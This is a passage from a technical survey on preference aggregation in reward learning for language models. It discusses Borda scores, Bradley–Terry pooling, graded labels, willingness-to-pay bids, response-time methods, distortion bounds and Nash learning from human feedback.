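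Arun Rajkumar and Shivani Agarwal had explored similar results in 2014 without considering hidden context. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) treat the result as a leading example of a training objective that acts as a voting rule even when its designers mean to stay neutral. The loss determines the rule, since a developer could also use the same labels to rank responses by how many others they beat by majority. However, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, among rules that give points for each place in a rater's ranking, only Borda's can be calculated from pairwise shares alone.

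The Borda order can differ from the order by average utility even when, in every pair of responses, most raters prefer the one with higher average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three responses and raters who always pick the response they prefer.

| | 60 per cent of raters | 30 per cent of raters | 10 per cent of raters | Average utility | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
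| Response A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 60 per cent |
| Response B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 65 per cent |
| Response C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 25 per cent |

Sixty per cent of raters prefer A to B, and A has more than twice B's average utility. But B beats C 90 per cent of the time, while A beats C only 60 per cent, so B has the higher Borda score. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these shares predicts that raters will choose B over A 54 per cent of the time. Without response C, the model would put A ahead of B by 0.41.

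Arrow's independence condition rules out this effect, which gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose the 60 per cent who like A best mark C above B, although they prefer B. Then B wins only 35 per cent of its comparisons and C wins 55 per cent, so A comes first. Raters paid by the hour may have no reason to misreport, but people who label a chatbot's answers to political questions, or customers who rate the product they use, might.

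Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda score replaces each rater's utility for a response with its percentile among that rater's utilities for all the responses, and then averages the percentiles across raters. If a rater's utilities follow a normal distribution, a response with average utility is at the 50th percentile, and responses one, two and three standard deviations above average are at the 84th, 98th and 99.9th. The first standard deviation therefore adds 34 percentile points and the third adds about 2, even though the rater gains the same amount of utility from each.

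They also checked the theorem in a simulation. Each option had a number between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 were worth their number to everyone, while the rest were worth twice their number to half the population and nothing to the other half, so every option's average utility equalled its number. The learned scores closely matched the Borda order and departed from average utility. The Borda rule ranks an option worth 0.5 to everyone, which wins 60 per cent of its comparisons, above the option with the highest average utility, which is worth 2 to half the population and 0 to the rest and wins 55 per cent.

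In practice, reward models don't meet the theorem's conditions. Developers compare only a few responses to each prompt, and the model's features determine which responses it can tell apart. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* divides the resulting error into two parts. A model with few features gives the same score to responses that raters distinguish. Adding features lets the model distinguish them, but can also expose more circular preferences, which no scores can fit. In experiments on synthetic data and three real preference datasets, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. Minimizing the loss therefore moves a reward model toward the Borda order, but an actual model may not reach it.

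### The Pell Grant example

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm the Borda order can cause with a company's chatbot that helps American high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers which responses they find helpful, including whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, a government aid programme for low-income students. Most of the customers come from high-income families and would rather read about something else, so training leads the chatbot to mention the grant less. This makes little difference to most students, but it seriously harms the low-income students who need the information to plan how to afford college.

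Suppose 80 per cent of the customers have a high income and lose 1 unit of utility from hearing about the grant, while the other 20 per cent gain 20 units. Average utility rises by 3.2 if the chatbot mentions the grant. But if everyone reliably picks the response they prefer, only 20 per cent of labels favour mentioning it, and the score gap is −1.39.

The company's customer base has too few low-income students. Recruiting more of them would help, but it might not be enough, because more representative sampling changes how many votes each group has without changing how much each vote counts. If 40 per cent of raters had a low income, average utility would rise by 7.4, but the score gap would still be −0.41.

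The problem also depends on the reward model lacking information about who is asking. If a student writes in her prompt that her family earns little, the reward model can learn that such students want to hear about the grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues saw something like this with a public dataset from Anthropic in which raters had judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The two sets of prompts were so different that a reward model trained on all the data could infer from the prompt which standard applied.

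The researchers wanted to hide whether a label reflected helpfulness or harmlessness, so they had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, relabel half of the data by the opposite standard. They then tested three reward models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness alone preferred the harmful response in 52.4 per cent of the pairs, and the one trained on harmlessness alone did so in 3.7 per cent. The pooled model did so in 25.1 per cent, a compromise that nobody had chosen. These figures come from a small language model and partly from machine labels, and they concern two standards rather than two groups of people. But raters who interpret "helpful" differently would create the same problem, and the prompt would not show which of them had supplied a label.

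### When the order matches average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues also identified a condition under which pooling does rank responses by average utility. A randomly chosen rater's utility for a response differs from that response's average utility by some amount. If this deviation has the same distribution for every response and is independent from one response to another, the Borda order is the order of average utility. The distribution must also meet a mild technical condition, which normal and uniform distributions satisfy. Opinion is then spread in the same way around each response's average, so a response with a higher average wins more comparisons.

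This assumption is plausible when raters broadly agree and their labels differ mainly because of random error, as they might when judging which of several explanations is clearest. It is much less plausible when people want different things. In the Pell Grant example, students disagree far more about the grant than about most other advice, so the deviations do not have the same distribution. The deviations are also not independent if someone who dislikes one long answer tends to dislike the next. In such cases the order may still be right, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

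The condition also assumes a common unit, since we need one to calculate the average and the deviations from it. Pooled labels cannot supply that unit, so a developer cannot use them to check whether the condition holds.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average utility from the same labels, even with unlimited data. Suppose there are two equally common types of rater, and response A is worth 0 to both. In one case, B is worth 3 to the first type and −1 to the second, so its average utility is 1. In another, B is worth 1 to the first type and −3 to the second, so its average utility is −1. In both cases, the first type always picks B and the second always picks A, so the labels split evenly. Any method that uses only the labels must therefore give the same answer in both cases and be wrong in at least one.

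The raters in these two worlds never waver, but Shirali and colleagues prove that average utility is also unrecoverable from anonymous labels when raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula. With a consistency of 1, B would get 61 per cent of the labels in the first world and 39 per cent in the second, so we could tell these two worlds apart. Other sets of preferences would still produce the same share of labels. Of the three raters discussed earlier, two preferred A by 0.5 and the third preferred B by 3, which gave A 43 per cent of the labels. A also gets 43 per cent if two raters prefer B by 1.76 and a third prefers A by 30. Average utility favours B by 0.67 with the original three raters and A by 8.8 with the new three.

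Echenique, Fallah and colleagues likewise conclude that binary choices from anonymous and varied raters are not enough to determine the population's average preference. The remedies all add information. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* argues for asking people to compare at least three responses at a time, because each answer then provides more information about one person's preferences and can help identify the different types of rater. The researchers behind InstructGPT lost this information when they split their contractors' rankings into pairs, because pooled pairs no longer show which judgements belong together. Even with complete rankings, we would have to assume how consistent each type of rater is before averaging utilities across types.

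### Sampling and the middling answer

A response's Borda score depends on which other responses it is compared with. Developers choose these, usually by having a language model write several answers to the same prompt, and they do not generally think of this as deciding whose preferences count. Shirali and colleagues show how much this choice can matter with an example in which two types of rater are equally common and all raters have a consistency of 1.

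| | Utility for type 1 | Utility for type 2 | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Response B | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Response C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Type 1 prefers A to B by 5 and type 2 prefers B to A by 6. Both types are nearly certain of their choice, so the two responses almost tie, with A getting 49.8 per cent of the labels. Their ranking can then depend on comparisons with C, which A wins 57 per cent of the time and B wins 52 per cent of the time. If C makes up 2 per cent of the responses in the dataset and the others appear equally often, the pooled model ranks B first. If C makes up 4 per cent, it ranks A first, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Shirali and colleagues stress that this effect persists even in the limit of infinite data.

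The order also depends on how consistent the raters are, even if they are all equally consistent. With the three responses in equal proportions, the pooled model ranks A first when every rater's consistency is 1, but ranks B first, as average utility does, when it is ½. As with two responses, pooling approximates adding up utilities when raters are inconsistent enough to be close to indifference, and gets closer to counting one vote per rater as they become more consistent. Less reliable labels can therefore produce a ranking closer to average utility, if there are enough labels and all raters are equally unreliable.

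Pooling can also favour a response that nobody likes very much. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, three equally common types of rater judge short, medium and long summaries. Type 1 gives them utilities of 0, 1 and 4, type 2 gives them 4, 1 and 0, and type 3 gives them 0, 1 and 0. The short and long summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, and the medium one has 1. But the medium summary wins because two of the three types mildly prefer it to the short one, and two mildly prefer it to the long one, while the remaining type in each case strongly prefers the alternative.

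The middling answer wins only narrowly, with 50.3 per cent of its comparisons against 49.8 per cent for each of the others. If all the raters were twice as consistent, it would win 59 per cent, and if they were half as consistent, it would win 48 per cent and come last. Pooling therefore favours the middling answer when most people's mild preferences are reliable enough to show up in their choices and the few with strong preferences have already reached the limit of their influence.

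Shirali and colleagues tested whether such reversals could arise outside invented examples, using a question that the Pew Research Center had put to 5,101 people. It asked how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four answers from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The researchers divided the respondents into Republicans, Democrats and people with no stated leaning, and estimated how much reward each group attached to each answer. When all four answers were sampled equally often, the third had the highest Borda score, although every group ranked it second or third. The fourth answer had the highest average reward, and ranked first among Republicans and second among people with no stated leaning. Shifting a fifth of the sampling probability from some answers to others changed which one had the highest Borda score.

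The survey is a rather artificial test, because people were predicting their own behaviour rather than judging what a chatbot should say. Estimating rewards from the answers also means assuming all three groups are equally consistent. If Republicans had answered more predictably than Democrats, the estimates would exaggerate how strongly Republicans felt, and the fourth answer might not have had the highest average reward.

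## Attempts to record preference strength directly

Pooled choices contain too little information to recover average utility, so one possible remedy is to collect more from each rater. Developers have asked raters to grade how much better one response is than the other. Researchers have also asked raters what they would pay for the better response, and timed how long they took to choose. Each measure is evidence of how strongly one person feels, but to pool them, someone still has to decide how one person's "much better", ten dollars or two seconds compares with another's.

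### Graded labels

When Meta trained Llama 2 in 2023, its raters marked the preferred response as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. The researchers converted each grade into a margin m and subtracted it from the score gap, so that the loss became

log(1 + e^−(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)).

In one version, the four grades, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better", had margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0. If the reward model scores the chosen response 1 point above the rejected one, the pair adds 2.13 to the loss when the rater called the chosen response significantly better, but only 0.31 when the rater called it negligibly better. Training therefore does more to widen the gap in the first case. Meta found that margins made the reward model slightly more accurate, mainly on pairs with a clear difference. It dropped them from Llama 3 in 2024 because they helped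 less as the data grew.

Nvidia published comparisons graded by preference strength, from 1 to 3, in its HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 datasets. In 2024 its researchers found that multiplying the whole loss by the grade worked better than subtracting the grade from the difference between the two responses' rewards. Multiplying makes a comparison graded 3 count as three identical labels.

These choices affect whose preference wins. Suppose rater 1 marks A, the response with the survival rates, as slightly better (a grade of 1), and rater 2 marks B as much better (a grade of 3). Without the grades, A and B score the same. With margins of 1 and 3, B scores 1 higher than A, which is the average of the two grades, counting grades for B as positive and grades for A as negative. Now suppose another rater also finds A slightly better.

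| How the loss uses the grades | Score gap |
|---|---|
| Ignores them | +0.69: A wins |
| Subtracts them as margins | +1.03: A wins |
| Treats a 1 as a 90 per cent chance of choosing that response, and a 3 as 99.9 per cent | +0.41: A wins |
| Multiplies each label's loss by its grade | −0.41: B wins |

Margins have little effect on which response scores higher because they barely change the weight of a label. When two responses have equal scores, a label with margin m contributes a gradient of size sigmoid(m), which is 0.73 for "slightly better" (a margin of 1) and 0.95 for "much better" (a margin of 3). A "much better" therefore counts 1.3 times as much as a "slightly better", and raters who find B much better need over 43 per cent of the labels to outweigh those who find A slightly better. If we multiply the loss by the grade instead, "much better" counts three times as much and they need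 only just over 25 per cent, but neither ratio is based on evidence about the raters.

Annotators agree more often when the grades are higher, which suggests that the grades carry some information. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, tested this on HelpSteer3. They took pairs that at least three annotators had judged and set one annotator's judgement aside. If all the others preferred the same response, they averaged those annotators' grades and checked whether the held-out annotator preferred that response too. When the average grade was 1.5 or less, the held-out annotator agreed in 96.35 per cent of 3,236 cases. When it was higher, the held-out annotator agreed in all 3,929 cases. The difference was 3.65 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3.0 to 4.3.

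So stronger grades do predict more agreement about which response is better. But the test leaves out every case in which the other annotators disagreed among themselves, so it does not show that annotators generally agree. Perfect agreement in 3,929 cases is also surprising, since people make mistakes. This may be because the published data exclude pairs on which annotators differed widely. If Nvidia had removed pairs with grades more than two steps apart, for example, nobody in the data could prefer the other response when two colleagues both gave a 3.

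If annotators follow the usual choice formula, their agreement depends on their consistency multiplied by the utility difference. Even taken at face value, the higher agreement after strong grades may therefore arise because one response is much better, or because the prompt is clear and people make fewer errors. Khorasani and colleagues point out that they did not observe the true utility difference or noise, so they cannot distinguish the two explanations. A grade of 3 might mean that the utility difference exceeds some fixed amount, or that it exceeds some multiple of the noise. In the second case, grades have the same ambiguity as choice frequencies.

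The researchers also trained language models both ways, estimating how noisy the judgements are for each prompt and subtracting the margin either before or after dividing by this estimate. Neither version was clearly better with a one-billion-parameter model. Margins without a noise estimate barely helped that model, whose responses beat those of ordinary direct preference optimisation on 50.5 and 50.6 per cent of prompts in two test sets. They helped an eight-billion-parameter model more, and it won on 58.1 and 54.8 per cent. Another reward model judged the responses, so the results cannot show whether margins give each person's preferences the right weight.

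People also use rating scales differently. Suppose two raters both prefer A by 2, in a common unit. One says "much better" whenever the difference exceeds 1, and the other reserves the phrase for differences above 4 and calls this one "slightly better". If we treat the grades as amounts, the first appears to care three times as much. The raters may grade differently because of temperament, language, or the responses each has seen before. Asking them how much they care would raise the same problem. Written instructions help, but they usually define the grades by the quality of the responses rather than by how much is at stake for the rater.

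Survey researchers can partly correct for differences in how people use a rating scale. In 2004 Gary King and colleagues asked people to rate both their own situation and short descriptions of invented people. If two respondents rate the same invented person differently, researchers can adjust the respondents' ratings of themselves to account for this. Developers could similarly have every rater grade the same few pairs of responses. But the adjustment assumes that everyone perceives the invented cases alike. For preference strength, the assumption is that the difference between the two responses in a shared pair is equally large for every rater, which is an interpersonal comparison.

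Developers can compare preference strength across annotators before training starts. Nvidia's published label for each pair combines several annotators' grades, so a developer who trains on it accepts that a 3 from one annotator means the same strength of preference as a 3 from another.

### Willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum chose money as their scale because they wanted 5 to be worth five times as much as 1, and they did not think ordinary rating scales had this property.

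They first proved that no training method can always select the most preferred chatbot if it uses only labels that record which response is better. Suppose two chatbots differ on just two prompts. One gives a better medical answer, and the other writes a better email. One developer cares more about the medical answer and another cares more about the email, but they agree on which response to each prompt is better, so they produce identical labels. A method that uses only those labels must select the same chatbot for both developers, even though they prefer different ones.

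This is similar to Siththaranjan and colleagues' proof about average utility, but it does not depend on people disagreeing, because even a single developer has to weigh one prompt against another. One could infer the weights from choice frequencies, but Whitfill and Slocum's example of the spelling error counts against this. They also found that training makes such trade-offs in practice. They followed 100 test comparisons through a run of direct preference optimisation, and 27 had a higher loss at the end than at the start, although the average loss fell.

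Five hired labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, gave more than 25,000 judgements on pairs of chatbot responses from two public datasets. Labellers usually stated the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. Some instead gave values relative to a reference improvement worth 1, and the resulting dataset includes both kinds of answer. The labellers reported that giving these values took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than only choosing the better response. The payments were hypothetical, so a labeller could state a large amount without losing money.

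The reward model then learns from the loss

(r(better) − r(worse) − bid)².

If many people bid on a pair of responses, A and B, the best-fitting score gap is the average bid, with bids for B counted as negative. Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, this loss does not cap the influence of someone with a strong preference. If two people each bid $1 for A and a third bids $3 for B, B gets the higher score. For small sums this is almost the same as Kaldor's compensation test, since B scores higher when those who prefer it could pay the others enough to accept it.

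Whitfill and Slocum compared this method with ordinary direct preference optimisation, which uses only the choices. Their version predicted held-out bids with 55.92 per cent less squared error. It had the advantage of being the only one trained on bids, but the result does show that the bids follow patterns in the responses and are not random. Their other argument from the bids is weaker. They say that the Bradley–Terry model implies a logistic distribution of strengths, and that the real bids are more tightly bunched. However, the model assumes a logistic distribution only for the noise in each choice, and does not restrict how utility differences vary from one pair of responses to another.

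In the most direct test, labellers gave choices and bids for three prompts, then said which of two chatbots that differed only on those prompts they preferred overall. Across 401 cases, training on the bids favoured the labeller's preferred chatbot 90 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for training on the choices. This is good evidence that a person's bids help predict that person's own trade-offs, but the test did not examine whether bids are comparable between people.

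Whitfill and Slocum also trained a seven-billion-parameter language model on the real bids.

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on bids |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1 per cent | 51.6 per cent |
| The same, weighted by bid | 52.8 per cent | 56.7 per cent |
| Pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8 per cent | 47.2 per cent |
| Pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7 per cent | 55.6 per cent |
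| Wins against GPT-4 on a set of hard prompts | 3.8 per cent | 5.9 per cent |

The bids changed which pairs the model got right but did not raise its overall accuracy. It did better on pairs with high bids and on pairs that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the researchers' classifier, judged to differ in substance, and worse on those that differed in style. With the bids, the model won about 55 per cent more often against GPT-4, but both versions lost nearly every time.

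Money has a common unit, but a dollar is not worth the same to everyone. Suppose each rater's utility is the logarithm of their income, as in the example of Robbins's rich man and poor man. A rich rater earns $10,000 a month and a poor rater earns $1,000. Each would gain 0.001 units of utility from the response they prefer, so each would give up at most 0.1 per cent of a month's income to get it. The rich rater bids $10 for A and the poor rater bids $1 for B. The average favours A by $4.50, although both raters would gain the same utility from getting their preferred response.

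The same thing would happen in the Pell Grant example, where 80 per cent of customers lose 1 unit of utility from hearing about the grant and the low-income students gain 20. If those students would pay $1 for a unit of utility and the others would pay $10, the average bid is $4 against mentioning the grant, although mentioning it raises average utility. Collecting bids removes the cap on the low-income students' influence, but weights their interests by their ability to pay. Whitfill and Slocum avoid this problem by assuming that utility is quasi-linear in money, meaning that an extra dollar is worth the same however much money someone has. The assumption is reasonable for one person and small sums, but not for comparing people whose incomes differ tenfold.

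They also divide each bid by the standard deviation of all the labeller's bids. The table adds a third rater, who is poor and cares three times as much as the others about everything a chatbot writes.

| | Welfare gain from preferred response | Bid | Standard deviation of all the rater's bids | Bid after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich rater | 0.001 | $10 | $5 | 2 |
| Poor rater | 0.001 | $1 | $0.50 | 2 |
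| Poor rater who cares more | 0.003 | $3 | $1.50 | 2 |

Dividing by the standard deviation corrects for income in this example, since the rich rater and the first poor rater now count equally. But it also removes the extra weight that the third rater should have. Someone's bids may all be high because they are rich or because they have more at stake, and the division treats both cases as a difference in units. It therefore makes an interpersonal comparison by assuming that everyone's preferences have the same spread.

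Whitfill and Slocum justify the division with a theorem that multiplying the scores by any positive constant doesn't change which chatbot is best. The theorem is correct, but it concerns a single preference and a single constant. Dividing each person's bids by a different number can change the result. Before the division, the rich rater's $10 bid for A outweighs the third rater's $3 bid for B, and afterwards the two tie.

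The researchers may not see dividing by the standard deviation as a problem, because their target is the developer's preference, not society's, and they say explicitly that they are not aggregating preferences across people. On this view, the labellers measure what the developer wants, and the division is like converting Fahrenheit to Celsius. This is a fair defence if the labellers are measuring the same thing and have judged similar pairs. They agreed about 67 per cent of the time on a small shared set, which suggests considerable error or different ideas of what is better. A developer who used the same method to combine the wishes of a varied public could not use this defence.

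### Response time

Someone who strongly prefers one option often chooses it quickly. The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists have used since the 1970s, offers a possible explanation. It treats a decision as a running total of evidence that starts at zero and changes over time. The total moves at a steady rate, called the drift, which equals the utility difference v = u_i(A) − u_i(B), plus random noise. The rater picks A if the total reaches the decision boundary b first and B if it reaches −b first. A cautious rater has a larger b.

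If the noise has size 1, the chance of picking A is sigmoid(2b × v), which is the usual choice formula with a consistency of 2b. The average response time is b/v times the difference between the chances of picking A and B.

| Boundary b | Consistency 2b | Utility difference v | Share of choices for A | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 73 per cent | 0.23 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 73 per cent | 0.92 |
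| 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 73 per cent | 0.06 |

The cautious rater with the mild preference takes four times as long to respond as the rater in the first row. Under this model, response times can therefore separate consistency from preference strength, which choices alone cannot do.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses response times to estimate average utility from anonymous labels. It gives each choice a number that depends on how long the choice took. If b is 1, a choice for A gets 3.0 after 0.25 units of time, 1.0 after 0.5 units, 0.16 after 1 unit, and nearly zero after 2 units. A choice for B after the same time gets the same number with a minus sign. The paper proves that the expected average of these numbers equals the average utility difference, however varied the raters' preferences are and even if each rater supplies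 only one label.

Calculating the numbers requires b, the distance to the boundary, which can be estimated from the fastest responses. Over a very short time, noise matters much more than drift, so how often people decide almost at once depends mainly on b. The estimate starts from L(λ), the average of e^(−λ × time) over all responses. When λ is large, only the fastest responses contribute much to this average, and −log L(λ) divided by √(2λ) approaches b. Combining L(λ) with L(4λ) removes most of the remaining error.

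In simulations with the boundary set at 1.25, this method's error kept shrinking as the researchers added data, while the Bradley–Terry estimate's error levelled off. This happened even though the researchers gave the Bradley–Terry estimate the true boundary, which their own method had to estimate.

The researchers also used real choices between sums of money, because the standard datasets of preferences between chatbot responses do not record response times. In data from a 2019 experiment, 98 people made 13,793 choices between a smaller sum today and $10 after a delay of between a day and a year. The researchers drew random samples of these choices, without the participants' identities, and estimated the average weight people give to money and to delay. With 5,000 choices, the direction of their estimate was about 3.6 degrees from the target, compared with about 6.5 degrees for the Bradley–Terry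 estimate.

This is a modest improvement, and the target is an average of the participants' individual Bradley–Terry estimates. Each estimate is a preference multiplied by that person's consistency, so participants who chose more predictably had more influence on the target. The experiment shows that response times help to reproduce this average from anonymous data, but not that the average gives each person the right weight.

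Echenique and colleagues present response time as a way to measure the intensity of preferences, and so to get the comparability that d'Aspremont and Gevers showed is needed to justify adding utilities. But Sen proved that measuring each person's intensity is not enough without a common unit. Echenique and colleagues get this unit by assuming that everyone has the same boundary, b. They acknowledge that this is "tantamount to assuming a common temperature in Bradley-Terry", because temperature is another name for consistency, which is 2b. Response times let us estimate the shared value instead of setting it to 1, but we still have to assume that everyone shares it.

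If boundaries differ between raters, one label per person is not enough to estimate each person's boundary. Echenique and colleagues prove that, as the data grow, their boundary estimate then approaches the lowest boundary in the population. Suppose 99 per cent of raters have a boundary of 1 and the rest, who are in a hurry, have a boundary of 0.5. A rater with a boundary of 1 who picks A after 0.5 units of time should count as preferring it by 1.0. As the estimate approaches 0.5, that rater counts as preferring A by only 0.008, which is almost indifference.

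Echenique and colleagues say that such differences are "not harmless", though the error is small if the boundaries are close together. They suggest estimating a separate boundary for each observed group, such as people who used the same interface. A developer who knew which labels came from which rater could estimate a boundary for each person. Even this would not produce a common unit, because the model also assumes that everyone's noise has the same size. If we double one rater's utility differences, boundary and noise together, neither the choices nor the response times change.

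The time a person takes to choose includes reading time. Someone comparing two long answers about cancer may spend a minute reading and a second deciding. Echenique and colleagues show how to correct for reading time if it is the same for everyone, and suggest treating the length of the responses as another feature that affects choices. They leave to future work the case where reading times vary unpredictably between people. A choice may also be quick only because the difference was easy to see, as with a spelling error, rather than because the preference was strong.

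*ResponseRank* takes a more cautious approach by comparing response times only within a group where they are likely to mean the same thing, such as the choices of a single rater. Within each group, the method sorts the comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger score gaps to the faster ones. If a rater makes one fast choice and one slow choice, and the scores of the chosen responses are ahead by s_1 and s_2, the training procedure tries to increase

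e^(s_1) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + 1) × e^(s_2) / (e^(s_2) + 1).

The first fraction increases as the gap for the fast choice grows. The 1 in each denominator stands for a gap of zero, and the gaps for both chosen responses should be larger than that. With only one comparison in a group, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

In simulations where some groups responded faster than others, the method matched the Bradley–Terry model's performance with 61 to 83 per cent of the data. The advantage disappeared when the researchers shuffled the response times, so it came from the times.

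The method doesn't need to decide whether a two-second response means the same thing for different raters, but it still fits one set of scores to all of them. Suppose one rater's preferences on three pairs have strengths of 3, 2 and 1, and another's have strengths of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If each responds faster when the preference is stronger, both produce the same ranking, and the loss gives both rankings the same weight. This is harmless if the raters share the same utilities and differ only in speed, as the method assumes. If their utilities differ, the method treats the second rater's mild preferences as equal to the first rater's strong ones.

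## Other rules for combining raters and the comparisons they need

Even with better records of how strongly each rater feels, someone must still decide how to weigh one person's preferences against another's. Other researchers have kept the ordinary labels and changed the rule for combining them. Some use only how often raters prefer one response to another. Others fit a separate reward model to each rater or group of raters and then combine the scores.

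### How far a rule can fall short

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare a rule with someone who knows everyone's utilities and picks the response with the highest average utility. The rule's distortion is the largest ratio, across all populations, of the average utility this person achieves to the average utility the rule achieves. The rule gets unlimited labels, so distortion excludes errors from small samples. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means that average utility may be as little as half of what was possible.

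They assume that every rater's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that all raters share one consistency, c. If each rater labels one pair and there are many responses, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

D = (c/4) / (sigmoid(c) − ½).

The numerator is the slope of the curve relating a response's utility to its chance of being picked, measured where the rater is close to indifferent. The denominator is the curve's average slope as the utility difference grows from 0 to 1. The two are nearly equal when c is small, because the curve is then almost straight.

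| Shared consistency c | Chance of picking a response worth 0 over one worth 1 | Lowest distortion any rule can guarantee (D) | Upper limit for standard training without a penalty (D²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 per cent | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 1 per cent | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.005 per cent | 5.0 | 25 |

To see why some loss is unavoidable, suppose that c is 4.6 and that 2.3 per cent of raters give response A a utility of 1 and every other response 0. The rest give A a utility of 0 and every other response 0.01. The first group picks A over any other response 99 per cent of the time, and the second group picks it 49 per cent of the time. These effects cancel, and the labels split evenly for every pair of responses. A's average utility is 0.0229 and that of every other response is 0.0098, but the labels would look the same whichever response was A. A rule can therefore do no better than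 choosing at random, and with many responses it will nearly always choose the wrong one.

If each rater labels several pairs, a rule could identify raters who keep picking the same response. But Gölz and colleagues prove that the limit still applies to any rule, including standard training, that gives little weight to a response that loses to every other response by majority.

Standard training also does worse than the limit. If developers drop the penalty for moving away from the starting model, training selects the response with the highest Borda score. The distortion is then above D but never above D², and for large c it is at least about c, which is twice D. The same result applies to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits a Bradley–Terry model to people's choices between chatbots, so the top chatbot may not have the highest average utility.

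The penalty makes the worst case much worse. Suppose c is 10 and 999 raters in 1,000 give response C a utility of 1, A 0.1 and B 0, while the remaining rater gives B a utility of 1 and the other two 0. A's average utility is then about 100 times B's. Suppose also that C makes up 99.9 per cent of the responses in the dataset, so nearly all the labels on A and B come from comparisons with C. Most raters almost never pick A or B over C. The remaining rater nearly always picks B over C but picks A over C only half the time. Across all raters, B wins 0.10 per cent of its comparisons with C and A wins 0.06 per cent, so B gets a higher score than A. If the starting model hardly ever writes C and the penalty keeps it that way, training moves the model towards B.

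In cases like this, the distortion can grow exponentially with c, and it has no upper limit if developers do not draw the two responses in a pair independently. However, this example depends on a dataset very different from the starting model's responses. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when the pairs come from the starting model, which is closer to what developers usually do.

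### Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues published in 2024, reaches the limit D. It uses the share of raters who prefer each response to each other one, instead of a single score per response. The method is based on a game in which two players each choose a response or a random mixture of responses. A player's payoff is the chance that a random rater prefers that player's response minus the chance that the rater prefers the opponent's. Nash learning trains the language model towards a mixture that no other mixture beats on average. Voting theorists call this mixture a maximal lottery.

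Nash learning gives all the probability to a response that beats every other by majority. In the voting example where each of three options beats the next by two votes to one, it gives each a third. It also avoids the error in the example where 60 per cent of raters gave response A a utility of 10. B had the highest Borda score there, but A had the highest average utility, and Nash learning picks A because 60 per cent of raters prefer it to each alternative.

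It also does not matter how often each response appears in the dataset, as long as developers have enough labels on every pair. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models tend to write several near-copies of one answer, and that the number of copies can change the scores in a pooled reward model.

Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning's distortion is at most D, whatever the starting model, the penalty or the choice of pairs. Nash learning finds a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats, so this mixture wins at least half its comparisons with the one that has the highest average utility. Given the shape of the choice curve, its average utility is therefore within a factor of D of the highest.

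With only two responses, though, Nash learning follows the majority of labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the stakes in the Pell Grant example are 0.05 for the 80 per cent of customers with high incomes and 1 for the rest. If c is 4.6, the high-income customers pick the response without the grant only 56 per cent of the time, so 55 per cent of all labels favour mentioning the grant and Nash learning correctly includes it. If c is 100, they pick the response without the grant 99 per cent of the time, and Nash learning leaves the grant out. Average utility is then 0.04, a fifth of the possible 0.2. This is consistent with the theorem because D is 50 when c is 100, so the guarantee is reassuring only if people with mild preferences often choose against those preferences.

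Nash learning doesn't take utilities as input, but its guarantee concerns average utility and so requires a common unit. Gölz and colleagues obtain this unit by assuming that all raters are equally consistent. If consistency varies, the guarantee holds only for the average of c_i × u_i, where c_i is rater i's consistency and u_i is their utility, so less consistent raters, such as tired ones, count for less.

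Distortion also depends on where each person's zero is set. If the best response has an average utility of 0.2 and the response a rule picks has 0.1, the ratio is 2. Moving everyone's zero so that both figures rise by 0.5 lowers the ratio to 1.17. Limiting utilities to between 0 and 1 restricts such moves but doesn't fix what a utility of 0 means for any particular person.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend Nash learning to chatbots that know something about their users and can answer them differently. The developer names the groups in advance, and they may overlap. With enough labels, every group gets a distortion of at most about D relative to the best fixed mixture of responses for that group. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response and the penalty allows the chatbot to give it, the group's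 distortion approaches 1. The researchers tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated choice per person. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning.

The method compares each group only with what that group could have had, so nobody has to weigh one group's gain against another's loss. But people also disagree within groups, and Brodkey and colleagues again assume that people are equally consistent and have utilities between 0 and 1.

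### The sign estimator

*The Sign Estimator* keeps a single reward model but replaces its loss. The usual loss keeps falling as the chosen response's score rises further above the rejected one's. The new loss depends only on which score is higher, so it counts the comparisons in which the model scores the rejected response higher. In practice, the researchers use a steep curve instead of an abrupt step, because training needs a slope to follow. With many labels, the best-fitting scores put the majority's choice ahead in every pair, if any set of scores can do so.

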